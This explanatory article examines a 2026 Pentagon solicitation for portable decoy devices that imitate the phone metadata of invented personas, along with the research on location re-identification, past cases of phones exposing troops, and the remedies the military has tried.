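# The Pentagon's plan for decoy cellphones with AI-generated personas

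## What does a phone reveal when nobody reads the messages?

In September 2026 the US Department of Defense was asking small companies for a portable device that would imitate the phone activity of invented people (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated ‘personalities’ for decoy cellphones*). The device is meant to mislead foreign armies and intelligence services that use AI to look for patterns in phone traffic.

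The request, called a solicitation, is for a design and then a prototype. It concerns metadata, which is data about a phone's activity, such as the time, place, device number and volume of traffic, not what anyone said or wrote. "Digital exhaust" is the solicitation's term for the metadata that a phone gives off automatically. Judging by the passages that Military Times quotes, the department fears that an adversary can use this exhaust to learn a unit's daily routine and notice the changes that come before a mission or a VIP visit. It also fears that an adversary can find sensitive buildings by looking at where phones gather or stop transmitting. An adversary can do all this without breaking any encryption because of the way a phone joins a network.

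### Registration and identifiers

A network can only deliver a call if it has the phone's approximate location. So when someone switches a phone on, it scans for the strongest signal, usually from the nearest tower, and sends that tower a registration request, which the tower passes to the operator's core network. In 5G, one part of the core handles registration and movement between towers, another authenticates the subscriber, and others manage data sessions and route the traffic (*From Description to Detection*, 2025).

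After that, the phone keeps contacting the network even when nobody is using it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which Open Casebook reprints, the US Supreme Court noted that most modern phones contact the network several times a minute whenever their signal is on. Each connection leaves a time-stamped record of the cell site. These records locate a phone more precisely where towers are close together, as in a city centre, than in open country. Operators keep them for ordinary business reasons, and *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* lists billing and troubleshooting among those reasons.

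To register, a phone has to show whose subscription it is using. The subscriber number is stored on the SIM card and is called the IMSI in 4G and the SUPI in 5G. It usually consists of a country code, an operator code and an individual number (Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues, *Protecting Subscriber Identifiers with Subscription Concealed Identifier (SUCI)*, US National Institute of Standards and Technology white paper, 2026). A 4G phone can send all three parts unencrypted, so a nearby receiver can pick them up. Since 2019 the 5G standards have let the phone encrypt the individual number so that only the home operator can read it, but operators can leave this protection off. Recent measurements suggest that most do. *5G-Shark* (Lasierra, Garcia-Aviles and colleagues, 2026) describes the protection as largely absent from current networks. Phones also lose it whenever they fall back to 4G.

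A phone's country and operator codes stay readable even with the encryption on, because networks need them for routing. Bartock and colleagues warn that an adversary could use the codes to pick out a roaming phone as an outlier. This could expose soldiers abroad, since a few dozen phones with American codes on one rural tower would stand out.

Once a phone has registered, the network gives it a temporary number so that the permanent one doesn't have to be sent repeatedly over the air. In 5G, the network also uses the temporary number to alert the phone when something arrives for it. The protection depends on how often the number changes. In earlier generations, some networks changed it so rarely that it could itself be used to track the phone. According to NIST, 5G is the first generation to define when the number must be changed, though Lasierra and colleagues add that the stronger methods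 of generating new numbers remain optional.

The device number, or IMEI, belongs to the handset, so a new SIM card does not change it. The designers of 5G prioritized protecting the subscriber's identity over the equipment's, and Lasierra and colleagues list the device number among the things the design leaves unprotected.

Phones also have Wi-Fi and Bluetooth radios, each of which uses a hardware address that receivers within some tens of metres can record. These addresses used to be fixed, but most current phones replace them with random ones that change from time to time. The advertising ID is a number that the phone's operating system makes available to apps so that advertisers can recognise the same phone in different apps. Apps include it in the data they send to their servers. Owners can reset or withhold it.

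### Who can see what

| Identifier | Network operator | Nearby receiver | App or data broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber number (IMSI or SUPI) | Yes | Yes, unless 5G encryption is on | Normally no |
| Temporary number | Yes, the operator issues it | Yes | No |
| Device number (IMEI) | Yes | In some cases | Normally no |
| Wi-Fi and Bluetooth addresses | No, unless it runs the hotspot | Yes, at short range | Mostly blocked on current phones |
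| Advertising ID | Not from the phone's registration | No | Yes, unless the owner withholds it |

The mobile operator has the fullest view because it sees every phone on its network, all day, and which subscription each one uses. At home, the operator is a domestic company subject to domestic law. For a deployed soldier, it may be a foreign company that an adversary owns, pressures or has hacked. Someone with a nearby receiver can monitor only a much smaller area but doesn't need anyone's cooperation.

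Apps and data brokers offer a third, inexpensive route. Apps collect location points, which brokers buy and resell. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) describes one broker's file, documented by journalists, that held more than 50 billion points from 12 million US smartphones, gathered over a few months. Brokers remove names and other direct identifiers from such files and market them as anonymous, but leave the movements at full resolution.

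Large platforms hold similar records. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) describes a Google service that logged a phone's location about every two minutes. Police investigating a robbery in Virginia obtained anonymised location points for every phone logged by the service within 150 metres of the scene over one hour. They then obtained a longer location history for some of those phones, and finally the identifying details of three users. A grand jury later charged one of the three.

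### Traffic analysis and pattern of life

End-to-end encrypted messaging apps protect the content of messages but do little to hide metadata, because the operator still has to find the phone and carry its traffic. Metadata can be as revealing as a message. Macdonald (2026) writes in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail* that location records can show where someone lives, works, worships and sees a doctor, and whose phones travel with theirs.

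Traffic analysis means drawing conclusions from who transmits, when, where and how much, without reading the messages. It is much older than the mobile phone. In the Second World War, the US Navy used it to work out how Japan had deployed its fleet, according to Military Times.

Over time, the analyst builds up a pattern of life, which is the regular routine of a person or group as seen in data. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also uses the term for drone video, in a call for surveillance software where one task is to judge whether a gathering fits the earlier pattern at a site. The routine is often dull in itself, but it gives an observer a baseline for noticing changes.

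Suppose an observer detects an average of 40 phones a night at a compound, and the nightly counts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, so about two nights in three fall between 37 and 43. One night the count is 28, which is 12 phones, or four standard deviations, below average. A count that low would occur by chance about once in 32,000 nights, or once in 86 years. Without reading any messages, the observer infers that a team has left.

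The count is statistical evidence that something changed, but the conclusion that a team has left is a guess about the cause. A tower fault, a public holiday or an order to lock phones away would produce the same number. Real counts also have more extreme nights than a bell curve predicts, and even if the curve fit perfectly, an observer watching a thousand such compounds should expect a false alarm of this size about once a month. A careful analyst would look for a second sign, such as a dozen phones turning up together at an airfield.

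In *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025) studied a public dataset of 100,000 phone users in Japan, in which the true dates and coordinates had been replaced with relative ones. They identified the city as Nagoya by comparing the density of points with population maps. They then sorted the 75 days into those with commuting peaks and those without. Five weekdays lacked the peaks, and only one stretch of the Japanese holiday calendar between 2015 and 2024 matched all five, which put the first day at 15 September 2019. Day 27, a Saturday, had the lowest activity in the busiest residential areas. That was 12 October, the day of Typhoon Hagibis. The phone data showed that something had disrupted people's routines, but identifying the typhoon as the cause required outside knowledge.

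### How few points single out one person

Counting phones reveals what a group does. Other researchers have studied how much data it takes to follow one person. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues, 2013) is the standard reference, and it uses fifteen months of records for 1.5 million people in a small European country. The operator logged the connecting antenna each time a customer made or received a call or text, about 114 times per person per month. Each phone had a random number in place of a name, and the times were accurate only to the hour.

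The researchers picked random points from one person's trace and checked whether anyone else's trace contained them. Four points were enough to single out 95% of people. The hardest cases took 11, according to MIT News' *How hard is it to 'de-anonymize' cellphone data?*. Making the data ten times coarser reduced uniqueness by only about a fifth, since uniqueness fell roughly as the one-tenth power of the resolution. Half the people in the sample were still unique when times were blurred to a 15-hour window, or places to a group of 15 towers.

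Gramaglia and Fiore found that most of a typical person's movement is easy to hide in a crowd, such as the commuters who share the same train every morning. The few unusual trips make the person identifiable. They give the example of a commuter who plays five-a-side football near work on Tuesdays and goes home late.

The main challenge to the 95% figure concerned the size of the dataset. A person's four points are more likely to match someone else's in a country of 60 million than in a sample of one million, and the privacy researcher Khaled El Emam estimated that only 1% of traces would be unique in a set of about 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) tested this in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, using three months of records for a million people. The share of people who could be singled out by three points fell from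 98% among 100,000 people to 93% among a million. Using a model, they estimated that four points would single out 93% of people in a population of 60 million.

That last number is an extrapolation, and de Montjoye was defending his own earlier result. The minimum that the three could prove, given some assumptions about how traces are distributed, is much lower, at 22% with four points and 87% with five. Still, El Emam's method did badly where they could check it. From a sample of 200,000 people, it predicted that two points would single out 30% of a million people, but the true share was about 70%. The claim that size alone protects people looks wrong, even if the figure for a whole country is uncertain.

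Operators often sell counts per area and hour with no individual traces, and a 2017 study claimed to rebuild personal traces from such counts. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) argues that this result may come mostly from matching people who share a home and a workplace, and finds no evidence of a real privacy breach in the study. This criticism doesn't apply to de Montjoye's result, since his data followed each phone separately. Changing a phone's number doesn't necessarily prevent tracking either. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks* (2025) used trips from Berlin and Beijing that carried no user numbers, and four random points were still enough to recover a significant share of a person's trips.

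A trace that is unique in a dataset still has no name attached. An observer must already have the four points from somewhere, and must then link the trace to a person. Making that link used to be slow work for a skilled analyst. Thees and colleagues gave the task to AI agents, which found the addresses where a phone spent its nights and working days, then searched public registers, company websites and social media. The agents correctly named 18 of 43 Swiss volunteers, at an average cost of $2.24 and 17 minutes each, and misidentified only one. The traces were simulated around the volunteers' real homes and workplaces, so they were cleaner than a broker's data would be. The method works best on single-family homes and may not produce a name for large apartment blocks. This suggests that a soldier whose phone spends every night in a barracks would be harder to name, at least until the soldier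 spends a weekend at home.

### Emitting less, or adding false activity

One of two ways to hide such a pattern is to emit less, which armies call emissions control, by switching phones off, leaving them behind, or banning them. To do this well, soldiers need some awareness of their own signals. In *Spectrum Monitoring and Awareness in Real-Time (SMART)*, a call to small companies that closed in March 2025, DARPA sought tools to help foot soldiers follow their emissions rules and build a pattern of life of the radio spectrum around them. Without such tools, a unit may wait hours or days for specialists to identify a signal.

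Switching phones off also shows up in the data. If everyone in the hypothetical compound turned off their phones for one night, the count would fall from 40 to zero, a far larger deviation than the one they were trying to hide. A permanent phone ban would avoid the sudden drop but may leave a noticeable gap in an area full of phones. The solicitation lists periods of inactivity among the clues that reveal a facility.

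The other way is to add false activity, which is what the Pentagon's request is about. Each device would produce the signals of at least two personas, or invented phone users, according to Military Times. In the example, switching on twelve personas as the team leaves would restore the average. Switching on six would bring the count to 34, and a count that low would occur by chance about one night in 44. Personas could also run all year in numbers that vary from night to night. If their count had a standard deviation of 6, the standard deviation of the total would be about 6.7, and the loss of twelve real phones would be an unremarkable dip of 1.8 standard deviations. Both methods work only against an observer who counts phones. An observer who follows individual phones would see twelve familiar traces stop on the same night, however many new ones appeared.

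## What did the Pentagon ask companies to build?

The Pentagon wants a device that can fool an observer who counts phones and, eventually, one who tracks them individually. Almost everything publicly known about the request comes from one article by the defence journalist Michael Peck, published on 4 September 2026. Military Times shared it with its sister papers for the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps, so it can look like five separate reports. Peck quotes some details from the solicitation and paraphrases others.

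### A box that passes for several phones

The department calls the device a "digital exhaust deception system". Peck reports that each one should have at least two personas and eventually four or more, weigh less than 2 pounds (about 900 grams), and have a battery life of up to 36 hours. American military requirements often pair a minimum with a more ambitious target, and the two persona figures seem to be such a pair. It is unclear whether 36 hours is a minimum or a target.

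Most of the research would probably go into making the decoy behave like phones in use, rather than into the hardware. An ordinary smartphone weighs about 200 grams, so four taped together would weigh roughly 1.8 pounds, and an observer would see four real phones with four real device numbers. Many phones last a day and a half with the screen off, and a decoy doesn't need a screen. But with no owners, the taped phones would stay in one place and produce only the background traffic of idle phones, whereas the department wants the device to "mimic realistic patterns of life to defeat automated network analysis".

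A unit needs fewer devices if each one can run more personas. In the earlier example, 12 of the 40 phones at a compound leave with a team. Replacing them would take six devices with two personas each, weighing up to 12 pounds in total, or three devices with four each. Someone would also have to stay behind to look after the devices. If a battery lasts 36 hours and there is no mains power, each device would need at least six recharges during a ten-day (240-hour) absence. Personas that vanished whenever a battery ran flat would give the adversary a new pattern to notice.

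The department says it is worried about people who use foreign mobile networks, and this affects the design. A box that only broadcast phone-like signals might mislead someone with a receiver nearby, but the network operator would have no record of those phones. To mislead the operator too, the device would need working subscriptions that the network accepts, and somebody would have to obtain them without revealing who they were for. Peck's article mentions location and device numbers among the data to mask, but it does not specify which kind of device the department wants or whether it should also imitate Wi-Fi and Bluetooth.

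### Two levels of performance

Peck writes that the device must at least defeat basic traffic analysis, and that the ultimate goal is to defeat behavioural tracking by advanced AI. The article gives no test for either, so "defeat" could mean that an analyst misses nine real departures out of ten, or only that the analyst becomes too unsure to act.

Basic traffic analysis relies largely on totals. To keep the compound's totals steady, a persona would only need to register on the right tower and produce a plausible amount of traffic at plausible hours. It wouldn't have to be convincing as an individual, because an analyst working from totals doesn't study individual phones closely.

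Behavioural tracking follows each phone over several weeks, so a phone that first appears on the evening a team leaves is suspicious even if its traffic that night looks natural. The unit would have to start the persona weeks earlier and keep its habits consistent from then on.

Even a perfectly convincing invented persona would not hide the fact that the traces of twelve real phones had stopped. To hide that, the device would have to imitate those phones, including their identifiers and patterns of use, or the soldiers would have to leave their phones behind for someone else to operate. Peck describes personas that mimic the behaviour of real people, which could be read to include impersonating particular soldiers, but none of the passages he quotes mentions this. Invented personas might still help if they came and went all year, because an observer used to seeing traces stop would have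 less reason to think twelve more were significant.

### The personas do not have to talk

The department describes personas that generate phone signals. The headline's phrase "AI-generated 'personalities'" suggests chatbots phoning each other, but this is probably a misreading. Peck notes that the solicitation does not specifically mention AI-created people chatting on their mobiles.

In principle, a device could produce the metadata of a conversation by making a call in which nobody speaks. But a hostile operator could usually hear the silence, since operators can usually listen to ordinary voice calls on their own networks. Encrypted app traffic would be safer because the operator cannot read it, so meaningless data would look much like a real message of the same size. The AI would then mainly decide when each persona is active, how much traffic it produces and perhaps where it goes.

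The Pentagon has shown interest in AI-made decoys before. An earlier Air Force topic, listed on the contract-tracking website HigherGov as *AI/ML-Generated Decoy Networks*, concerned fake computer networks. Other Pentagon requests have involved invented people with faces and social media accounts, who would have to carry on a conversation or at least maintain a profile.

### Three phases, and who pays for them

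The Pentagon made the request through Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a federal programme that pays companies with up to 500 employees to do research the government wants. Each request is called a "topic", and the work has three phases.

In Phase I of the decoy project, a company would produce a design concept and algorithms and list any proprietary software needed for "AI-enabled mission planning and operations". In Phase II it would build a prototype. In Phase III it would deliver finished mission-management software and rugged boxes in two sizes, one about as big as a Wi-Fi router for a team and a puck-sized one for a single person. Peck does not explain what the software would do. Presumably a unit would use it to schedule the personas around an operation, for example by starting them a month early and keeping them active while the team is away.

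HigherGov's *Silencing with Acoustic Rainbow Emitters* (2026), a listing for an unrelated topic, describes the programme's general rules. Phase I assesses an idea's technical merit, feasibility and commercial potential. Phase II funding depends on the Phase I results, and typically only Phase I winners can compete for it.

The award sizes for the decoy topic are unknown, but three comparisons give the usual scale. One is from the 2025 version of the same listing, HigherGov's *Silencing with Acoustic Rainbow Emitters (SWARE)* (2025), for a US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) topic. The other two, for DARPA and the Army, are from Granted, a website that lists research funding.

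| Issuer | Phase I | Phase II | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOCOM, one topic, 2025 | $50,000 to $250,000 | $750,000 | HigherGov |
| DARPA, typical awards, 2026 | $50,000 to $250,000 | $750,000 to $1.8 million | Granted |
| Army, limits in March 2021 | $111,500, plus a $56,000 option | $1.1 million | Granted |

A company that completed both phases might receive between $0.8 million and $2 million, which would pay a small team of engineers for a year or two. That is not much for a system that is supposed to beat advanced AI, unless the company already has most of the technology.

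SBIR does not fund Phase III, which includes the router-sized and puck-sized boxes. The company has to find money elsewhere, such as from a military programme with its own budget or a private customer.

The solicitation also suggests civilian uses. According to Military Times, the department argues that hiding phone metadata "directly translates" to protecting companies' valuable assets, staff and intellectual property from commercial espionage and tracking. An executive negotiating a merger abroad has some of the same worries as a soldier, since a rival could learn a lot by tracking which offices the executive visits. But the solicitation may suggest these uses because SBIR judges projects partly on their commercial potential, so the passage is weak evidence that companies want such a device. A business would also need permission to run invented subscribers on somebody else's network.

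### How far such projects usually get

According to Granted, the Army typically received about 2,000 proposals a year for Phase I, the first step, and funded 10 to 13% of them, or about 200 to 260. Those figures date from around 2021 and cover every Army subject, so they give only a rough idea of a company's chances on the decoy topic. An agency can fund several companies under one topic, or none.

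Searches have found no reliable figure for how often a topic leads to equipment that troops use. That figure matters more than the selection rate, which can't substitute for it because a company can win both awards, deliver a working prototype and still find no military programme willing to buy the finished product.

Congress tried to narrow this gap when it renewed the programme in 2026. According to NAVSEA, the command that buys and maintains the US Navy's ships, contracting officers now get more training on Phase III awards, and agencies can give additional Phase II awards, called strategic breakthrough allocations, to companies with effective solutions in critical technology areas. A company needs at least one earlier Phase II award to qualify, and the agency must complete the contract within 90 days of choosing the company, according to the Navy SBIR/STTR Program's *Transitions Newsletter*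 (2026). A firm that built a good phone decoy in Phase II might get a second round of money before it had to find a buyer. It is too early to tell how well the changes work.

The programme is also slow. Under the Army's 2021 rules, Phase I lasted up to six months and Phase II up to two years. On that schedule, a company starting in early 2027 could still be working on its prototype in mid-2029. A company that already had a suitable design might go faster, since SBIR lets some topics skip Phase I. By 2029, the "advanced AI" that the device has to defeat will have changed, so the prototype will have to be judged against what adversaries are using then.

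### Which part of the Pentagon issued it?

The decoy request came out in the first months after a long interruption to SBIR. The law behind the program lapsed in the autumn of 2025, which delayed topics already in preparation. SOCOM had announced its acoustic topic that September and planned to take applications from November, but reissued it under the same number on 13 April 2026. President Trump signed the renewal that day, and it runs until 30 September 2031, according to Autonomy Global's *Show Me The Quan!*. The department published more than 90 topics the same day. The Department of War (the newer name for the Department of Defense) announced the restart in a press release, *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization* (2026).

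New topics now appear on the first Wednesday of every month. In 2024 and 2025, the department's joint releases came about four months apart, judging by the dates in the Department of War's *Funding Overview*. During the pre-release stage, companies can ask the person responsible for a topic technical questions directly. Once the topic opens, they submit proposals and all questions and answers become public, according to slides from the Navy SBIR/STTR Program's *DON SBIR Office Hours* (2026).

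Peck writes that the decoy topic opens on 23 September and closes on 21 October. Granted's *DoW SBIR 2026 BAA Release 6* lists the same dates for Release 6 of the 2026 programme, so the topic almost certainly belonged to that release. Pre-release began on 2 September, which would mean Peck was writing two days into it and nearly three weeks before any public questions and answers. The department could have clarified or changed a requirement after the article appeared.

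Peck does not identify which part of the department issued the topic, and searches found no official topic page, topic number, public questions and answers, or award. The page may well exist, since the government's sbir.gov website warns that its listings are copies and may be out of date. The official versions are on the department's portal.

An official listing would settle the question. The sbir.gov entry for another 2026 topic, *Advanced Stand-Off Detection of Concealed Materials (ASDCM)* (2026), shows the issuer, the dates and a long list of required capabilities. In its number, SOC26BZ04-DV004, "SOC" stands for SOCOM, "26" for the year and "04" for the release. A Release 6 topic should have "06" instead. At least eight parts of the department issued topics in the first three releases of 2026, judging by the prefixes in a list from G2Xchange, a website that tracks federal contracts.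 They include the Army, the Air Force, the Navy and the agency that manages military supplies.

Some of these are less likely than others. The Navy's only topic in Release 6 skipped Phase I, while the decoy project has a Phase I. DARPA had seven topics, but five came from its biology office, according to Granted's *Five of Seven Topics Came From One Office* (2026), and a sixth came from its Tactical Technology Office, so at most two could plausibly concern phones. No evidence links SOCOM to the topic. Its small teams work abroad and would have an obvious use for a box that one person can carry, but the Army and the Air Force also send small teams abroad.

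The lack of an award means little so far, because proposals closed on 21 October 2026 and agencies usually take several months to choose companies and sign contracts. Until a contract or the topic page turns up, only the department and the bidders can check Peck's paraphrases against the full text, including the two performance levels that determine how difficult the whole project is.

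## How have phones exposed soldiers, and what else has been tried?

In the passages Peck quotes, the Pentagon describes what an adversary could learn from soldiers' phones but gives no example of an adversary doing this. Most of the official evidence comes from other documents that appeared in 2026, when US forces in the Middle East were fighting Iran. These documents suggest that the danger is real, but most of them concern a different kind of data than a decoy phone would falsify.

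### What officials disclosed in 2026

The latest remarks, from October, concern commercial networks of cameras and licence plate readers. Officials from US Transportation Command, which moves troops and weapons around the world, spoke anonymously to Vincent (2026) for *U.S. military building resilience against emerging OPSEC risks from automated surveillance networks*. They said these networks make it easier to track service members' routines and spot signs that a unit is about to deploy. One official said that the most advanced AI models help hostile users exploit such data on a larger scale than before. This official worried less about a camera reading one licence plate than about someone working out the purpose of a journey from its timing.

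The solicitation reflects the same fear, that AI makes routine movements easier to interpret. But the officials gave Vincent no example of an adversary doing this, and they weren't talking about phones. A decoy phone wouldn't help much against a plate reader. If a unit's trucks pass one at 3 a.m., the observer knows they have left, no matter how many personas are still active in the barracks.

On 4 September, the day Peck's article came out, a Democratic senator from Oregon and a Republican representative from North Carolina asked the Pentagon's inspector general to find out why location data from US military sites was still for sale. Their letter (Wyden and Harrigan, 2026) cited recent reports and an unpublished study by a defence contractor on how easily a buyer can track movements to and from sensitive sites. Three days later, TechRadar ran the headline *US military troops can still be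 hit by targeted attacks* (Fadilpašić, 2026), which makes a stronger claim than the letter, since the sale of data is not evidence that anyone has used it in an attack.

The closest thing to a confirmed case comes from written answers that U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, gave Wyden's office in April. The office had asked whether adversaries were using commercial location data to target CENTCOM personnel. CENTCOM said yes, citing "multiple threat reports" of adversaries exploiting such data to "target or surveil" Americans in the region (U.S. Central Command, 2026). It had told the staff responsible for protecting troops about the threats and given them assessments of how adversaries could use the data for targeting.

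Wyden (2026) and 13 other members of Congress made the answers public on 28 May and wrote that the Pentagon had never before confirmed such a thing in an active war zone. Satter (2026) reports in *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says* that the lawmakers had asked the military for more details without success.

CENTCOM named no adversary, attack, casualty or data broker, and did not say when the reports came in or how reliable they were. Given the wording "target or surveil", the reports could all have been about surveillance. A threat report can also be a warning about what someone might do.

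Later accounts make firmer claims than CENTCOM's answers did. In September, Wyden and Harrigan wrote that CENTCOM had confirmed the use of location data to target troops, omitting "or surveil". TechRadar's June headline, *US soldier's personal phones allowed enemies to track positions and target troops* (Amir, 2026), refers to personal phones and to tracking in real time, neither of which CENTCOM mentioned when it described the threat reports. Data from brokers can be hours or days old by the time a buyer gets it, so it is better for learning where troops sleep than for following a patrol.

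CENTCOM's reply refers to commercial location data, which comes largely from apps, whereas the decoy solicitation is about foreign mobile networks, where the operator sees each phone register. A box that only registered personas on a network would add nothing to a data broker's file, so an adversary who bought the file would see the real soldiers and none of the invented ones. To appear in it, a persona would have to run ordinary apps that send plausible locations to advertising companies. Peck does not report whether the department wants that.

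### Earlier cases

Journalists had already shown that location data from brokers could expose soldiers. In 2024, an international group of reporters got a free sample from a US broker, containing 3 billion location points from 11 million devices. According to Wyden's letter, they found 12,313 devices that seemed to spend time at or near at least 11 military sites in Germany, and followed people's movements off base. Some of the devices probably belonged to civilian staff or neighbours.

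The deadliest and most disputed incident that officials have blamed on phones happened just after midnight on 1 January 2023. Ukrainian rockets hit a vocational school in Makiivka, in the Russian-occupied part of Ukraine's Donetsk region, where newly mobilised Russian soldiers were living. Russia put the death toll at 89, while Ukraine claimed about 400. Within days, the Russian general Sergei Sevryukov said the main cause was that many soldiers had switched on and used their phones against orders, which had let Ukraine work out their coordinates.

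This is technically plausible. Hundreds of Russian phones in one building, many of them calling home at New Year, would stand out to anyone with access to the local network or a receiver within range. But the explanation also suited the army's leaders, because it blamed the victims. Russian critics asked why commanders had put so many men together within reach of Ukrainian rockets, reportedly near stored ammunition. The war blogger Semyon Pegov found the phone story unconvincing and suggested that a drone or a local informant could have located the school. Serhii Cherevatyi, a Ukrainian military spokesman, agreed that using the phones was a mistake, but said the main reason was Russia's failure to hide the deployment. Without Ukraine's account of how it chose the target, it's hard to say whether phones were the first clue, a confirmation or irrelevant.

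If Sevryukov was right, Ukraine was using network or radio signals, which makes Makiivka closer to the solicitation's scenario than CENTCOM's threat reports are. But adding a few personas to the school would have made things worse by making the crowd look bigger. Decoys could have helped only by creating equally convincing crowds of soldiers in empty buildings.

Strava, an app for recording runs and bike rides, exposed US bases without the involvement of a mobile operator or broker. In November 2017, it published a world map of its users' combined activity, without names. The following January, an Australian student, Nathan Ruser, pointed out that US bases in Syria and Afghanistan were easy to find on the map as bright shapes in dark surroundings, because hardly anyone else there was recording exercise. Many of the bases were already known, so the map was probably more useful for seeing which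 paths people regularly used in and around them than for locating them. No publicly known attack followed.

The Pentagon knew about the broader problem by 2016. That year, according to Wyden's letter, a government contractor used phone location data that anyone could buy in a briefing for officers at Joint Special Operations Command. The contractor had followed phones from bases used by US special operations units to an abandoned cement factory in Syria, reportedly a staging area for those forces and their allies.

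### Taking the phones away

Since then, the US military and Congress have tried or considered several remedies other than decoys. Most deal with apps and data brokers. A ban on phones is the only one that also keeps data from mobile operators and nearby receivers.

| Measure | Operators and nearby receivers | Apps and data brokers | Photos and videos posted by soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone ban, if everyone obeys | Closed | Closed | Closed for phones, open for other cameras |
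| Limits on geolocation | Open | Partly closed | Open |
| Managed phones | Open | Partly closed, on issued phones only | Open on personal phones |
| Advertising ID disabled | Open | Partly closed | Open |
| Limits on data brokers | Open | Partly closed | Open |

CENTCOM told Wyden's office in April that it does not forbid personal smartphones in its region. But many deployed troops have to lock their phones away, and special operations forces may ban them on particularly sensitive missions, according to *US military may require some troops in Mideast to surrender cell phones* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Aaj News. In late July, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that some troops in Jordan expected to have to hand over their phones within days. A third said commanders in the region were considering the step.

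The immediate worry in July was video, not metadata. Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, had written to the troops that Iran knows when it has fired a missile but often can't tell whether it hit a crowded building or empty tarmac. Footage from soldiers' phones, which journalists then describe and analyse, shows Iran what it hit. Decoy phones would not prevent this. A phone ban would prevent some of it, but one of the videos Cooper complained about was filmed with smart glasses.

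Vehicles may be another gap. Wyden's office asked whether government vehicles in the region were sending location data to their manufacturers, and CENTCOM referred the question to the individual services. The larger difficulty is getting troops to obey phone bans. According to Sevryukov, the soldiers at Makiivka were already under one. American troops also have strong reasons to break a ban, since many rely on their phones to tell their families they are safe.

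### Changing the settings

A milder approach is to let soldiers keep their phones but stop the phones from sharing their location. In August 2018, after the Strava episode, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan barred personnel in operational areas from using geolocation features on government and personal devices, though commanders could make exceptions. The order targeted fitness trackers and apps that record GPS coordinates, but it could not hide a phone from its mobile operator.

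CENTCOM has a geolocation policy, dated 4 December 2025, that gets stricter as the official threat level rises. The command went to the highest level on 28 February 2026, so its tightest restrictions had been in force for just over six weeks when it told Congress about the threat reports. The reports may predate those restrictions, so they don't prove that the restrictions failed. But CENTCOM acknowledges in its guidance that switching off geolocation on a commercial device does not always disable it completely. On a personal phone, the policy also depends on the owner finding the right settings and leaving them alone.

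Managed phones, which are government-issued phones whose settings an administrator controls remotely, remove some of that uncertainty. In April, CENTCOM was moving its phones to a new management server that would let it switch off location services completely, and it expected to finish on 6 May. Senator Ron Wyden's office confirmed in *Foreign Adversaries Are Using Commercial Location Data to Target U.S. Servicemembers* (2026) that CENTCOM first gained this ability in May, more than two months into the fighting.

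Even when a phone is perfectly managed, its operator holds data about its use. *Audit of the Security Over the DoD's Unclassified Wireless Telecommunications* (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2025) announced a review, requested by Senators Wyden and Eric Schmitt, of whether the Pentagon was securing the service it buys from phone companies. In results released in October 2026, investigators found that officials had not checked whether the companies adequately protected data that could reveal where troops were and whom they contacted, according to *Hegseth Accused of Exposing Troops to Enemy Spies* (Latchem and Neal, 2026). The armed forces had more than 568,000 wireless lines in January 2026. The finding concerns missing checks rather than a known leak, but it suggests that the Pentagon has paid less attention to operators than the decoy solicitation would imply. A phone that roams abroad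 also depends on a foreign operator, over which the Pentagon has no such contractual control.

### Disabling the advertising ID

The advertising ID has received the most attention in Congress. A broker can use it to join the location points that different apps record into one trail, and without it the broker has to find another way to match them. Disabling the ID is therefore sensible as well as easy, and US security agencies have recommended it for years.

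The services were slow to block advertising IDs on mobile devices. The Army said it had blocked them on Windows computers since before 2021, but by default on Android and Apple devices since at least February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US military turns off ad trackers on devices* (2026). The Air Force began blocking them on its Windows and Android devices on 23 July 2026 and finished four days later. It told Wyden that the setting was also in force on iPhones and iPads but did not say when it took effect. The Navy gave no date.

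As of April, CENTCOM had centrally turned off personalised advertising on government phones, but users could still edit a separate setting for "Ad Targeting Information". Wyden's letter treats this as confirmation that the advertising ID was still active. But when his office asked whether CENTCOM's phones were configured to disable the ID, CENTCOM answered "Yes" and then added the exception, so the two sides may have meant different things by "disabled".

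Zach Edwards, co-founder of the privacy company Decryptads, told Reuters that disabling the ID will essentially keep military devices out of many vendors' bulk sales of location data. He added that someone could still track them in more complicated ways, such as combining a device's technical details with network data. This fits the research on trips in Berlin and Beijing described earlier.

Wyden and Harrigan offered three possible reasons why data from military sites was still for sale in September. Parts of the military may not have fully disabled the IDs, or may have done so only recently. Brokers may be able to match a phone's data without the ID. Or all the data may come from personal phones that soldiers and contractors bring to work. TechRadar's summary line on Fadilpašić's article, "Government-issued devices are safe", is true only if the last explanation is right. The two lawmakers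 were asking the inspector general to find out.

They also proposed that the inspector general do this by searching the location data that the Pentagon and other agencies already buy, finding phones at military bases, and checking whether they are government or personal ones. If nearly all of them were personal, further work on the settings of issued phones would achieve little. The better remedy would be the one Wyden's group had suggested in May, requiring personnel to disable the ID on any personal phone they bring onto a base or take on an overseas deployment.

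### Limiting the data brokers

Unlike measures on the phone itself, rules for data brokers can protect soldiers who never change their settings. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 already restricts sales of sensitive American data, including bulk precise location data, to buyers linked to six countries, among them Iran, Russia and China. The law firm Baker McKenzie thought the CENTCOM disclosure could prompt early enforcement of the rule, and perhaps new legislation.

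The weak point is resale. Satter notes that location data sometimes passes through complex networks of intermediaries, so an American broker may sell to a company in a friendly country without knowing who the final buyer is. Apps and brokers based abroad may be beyond the reach of American law. The lawmakers also want the Pentagon to enrol personnel who live in California in a state system that lets residents ask all registered brokers at once to delete their data, but this would cover only a fraction of the force.

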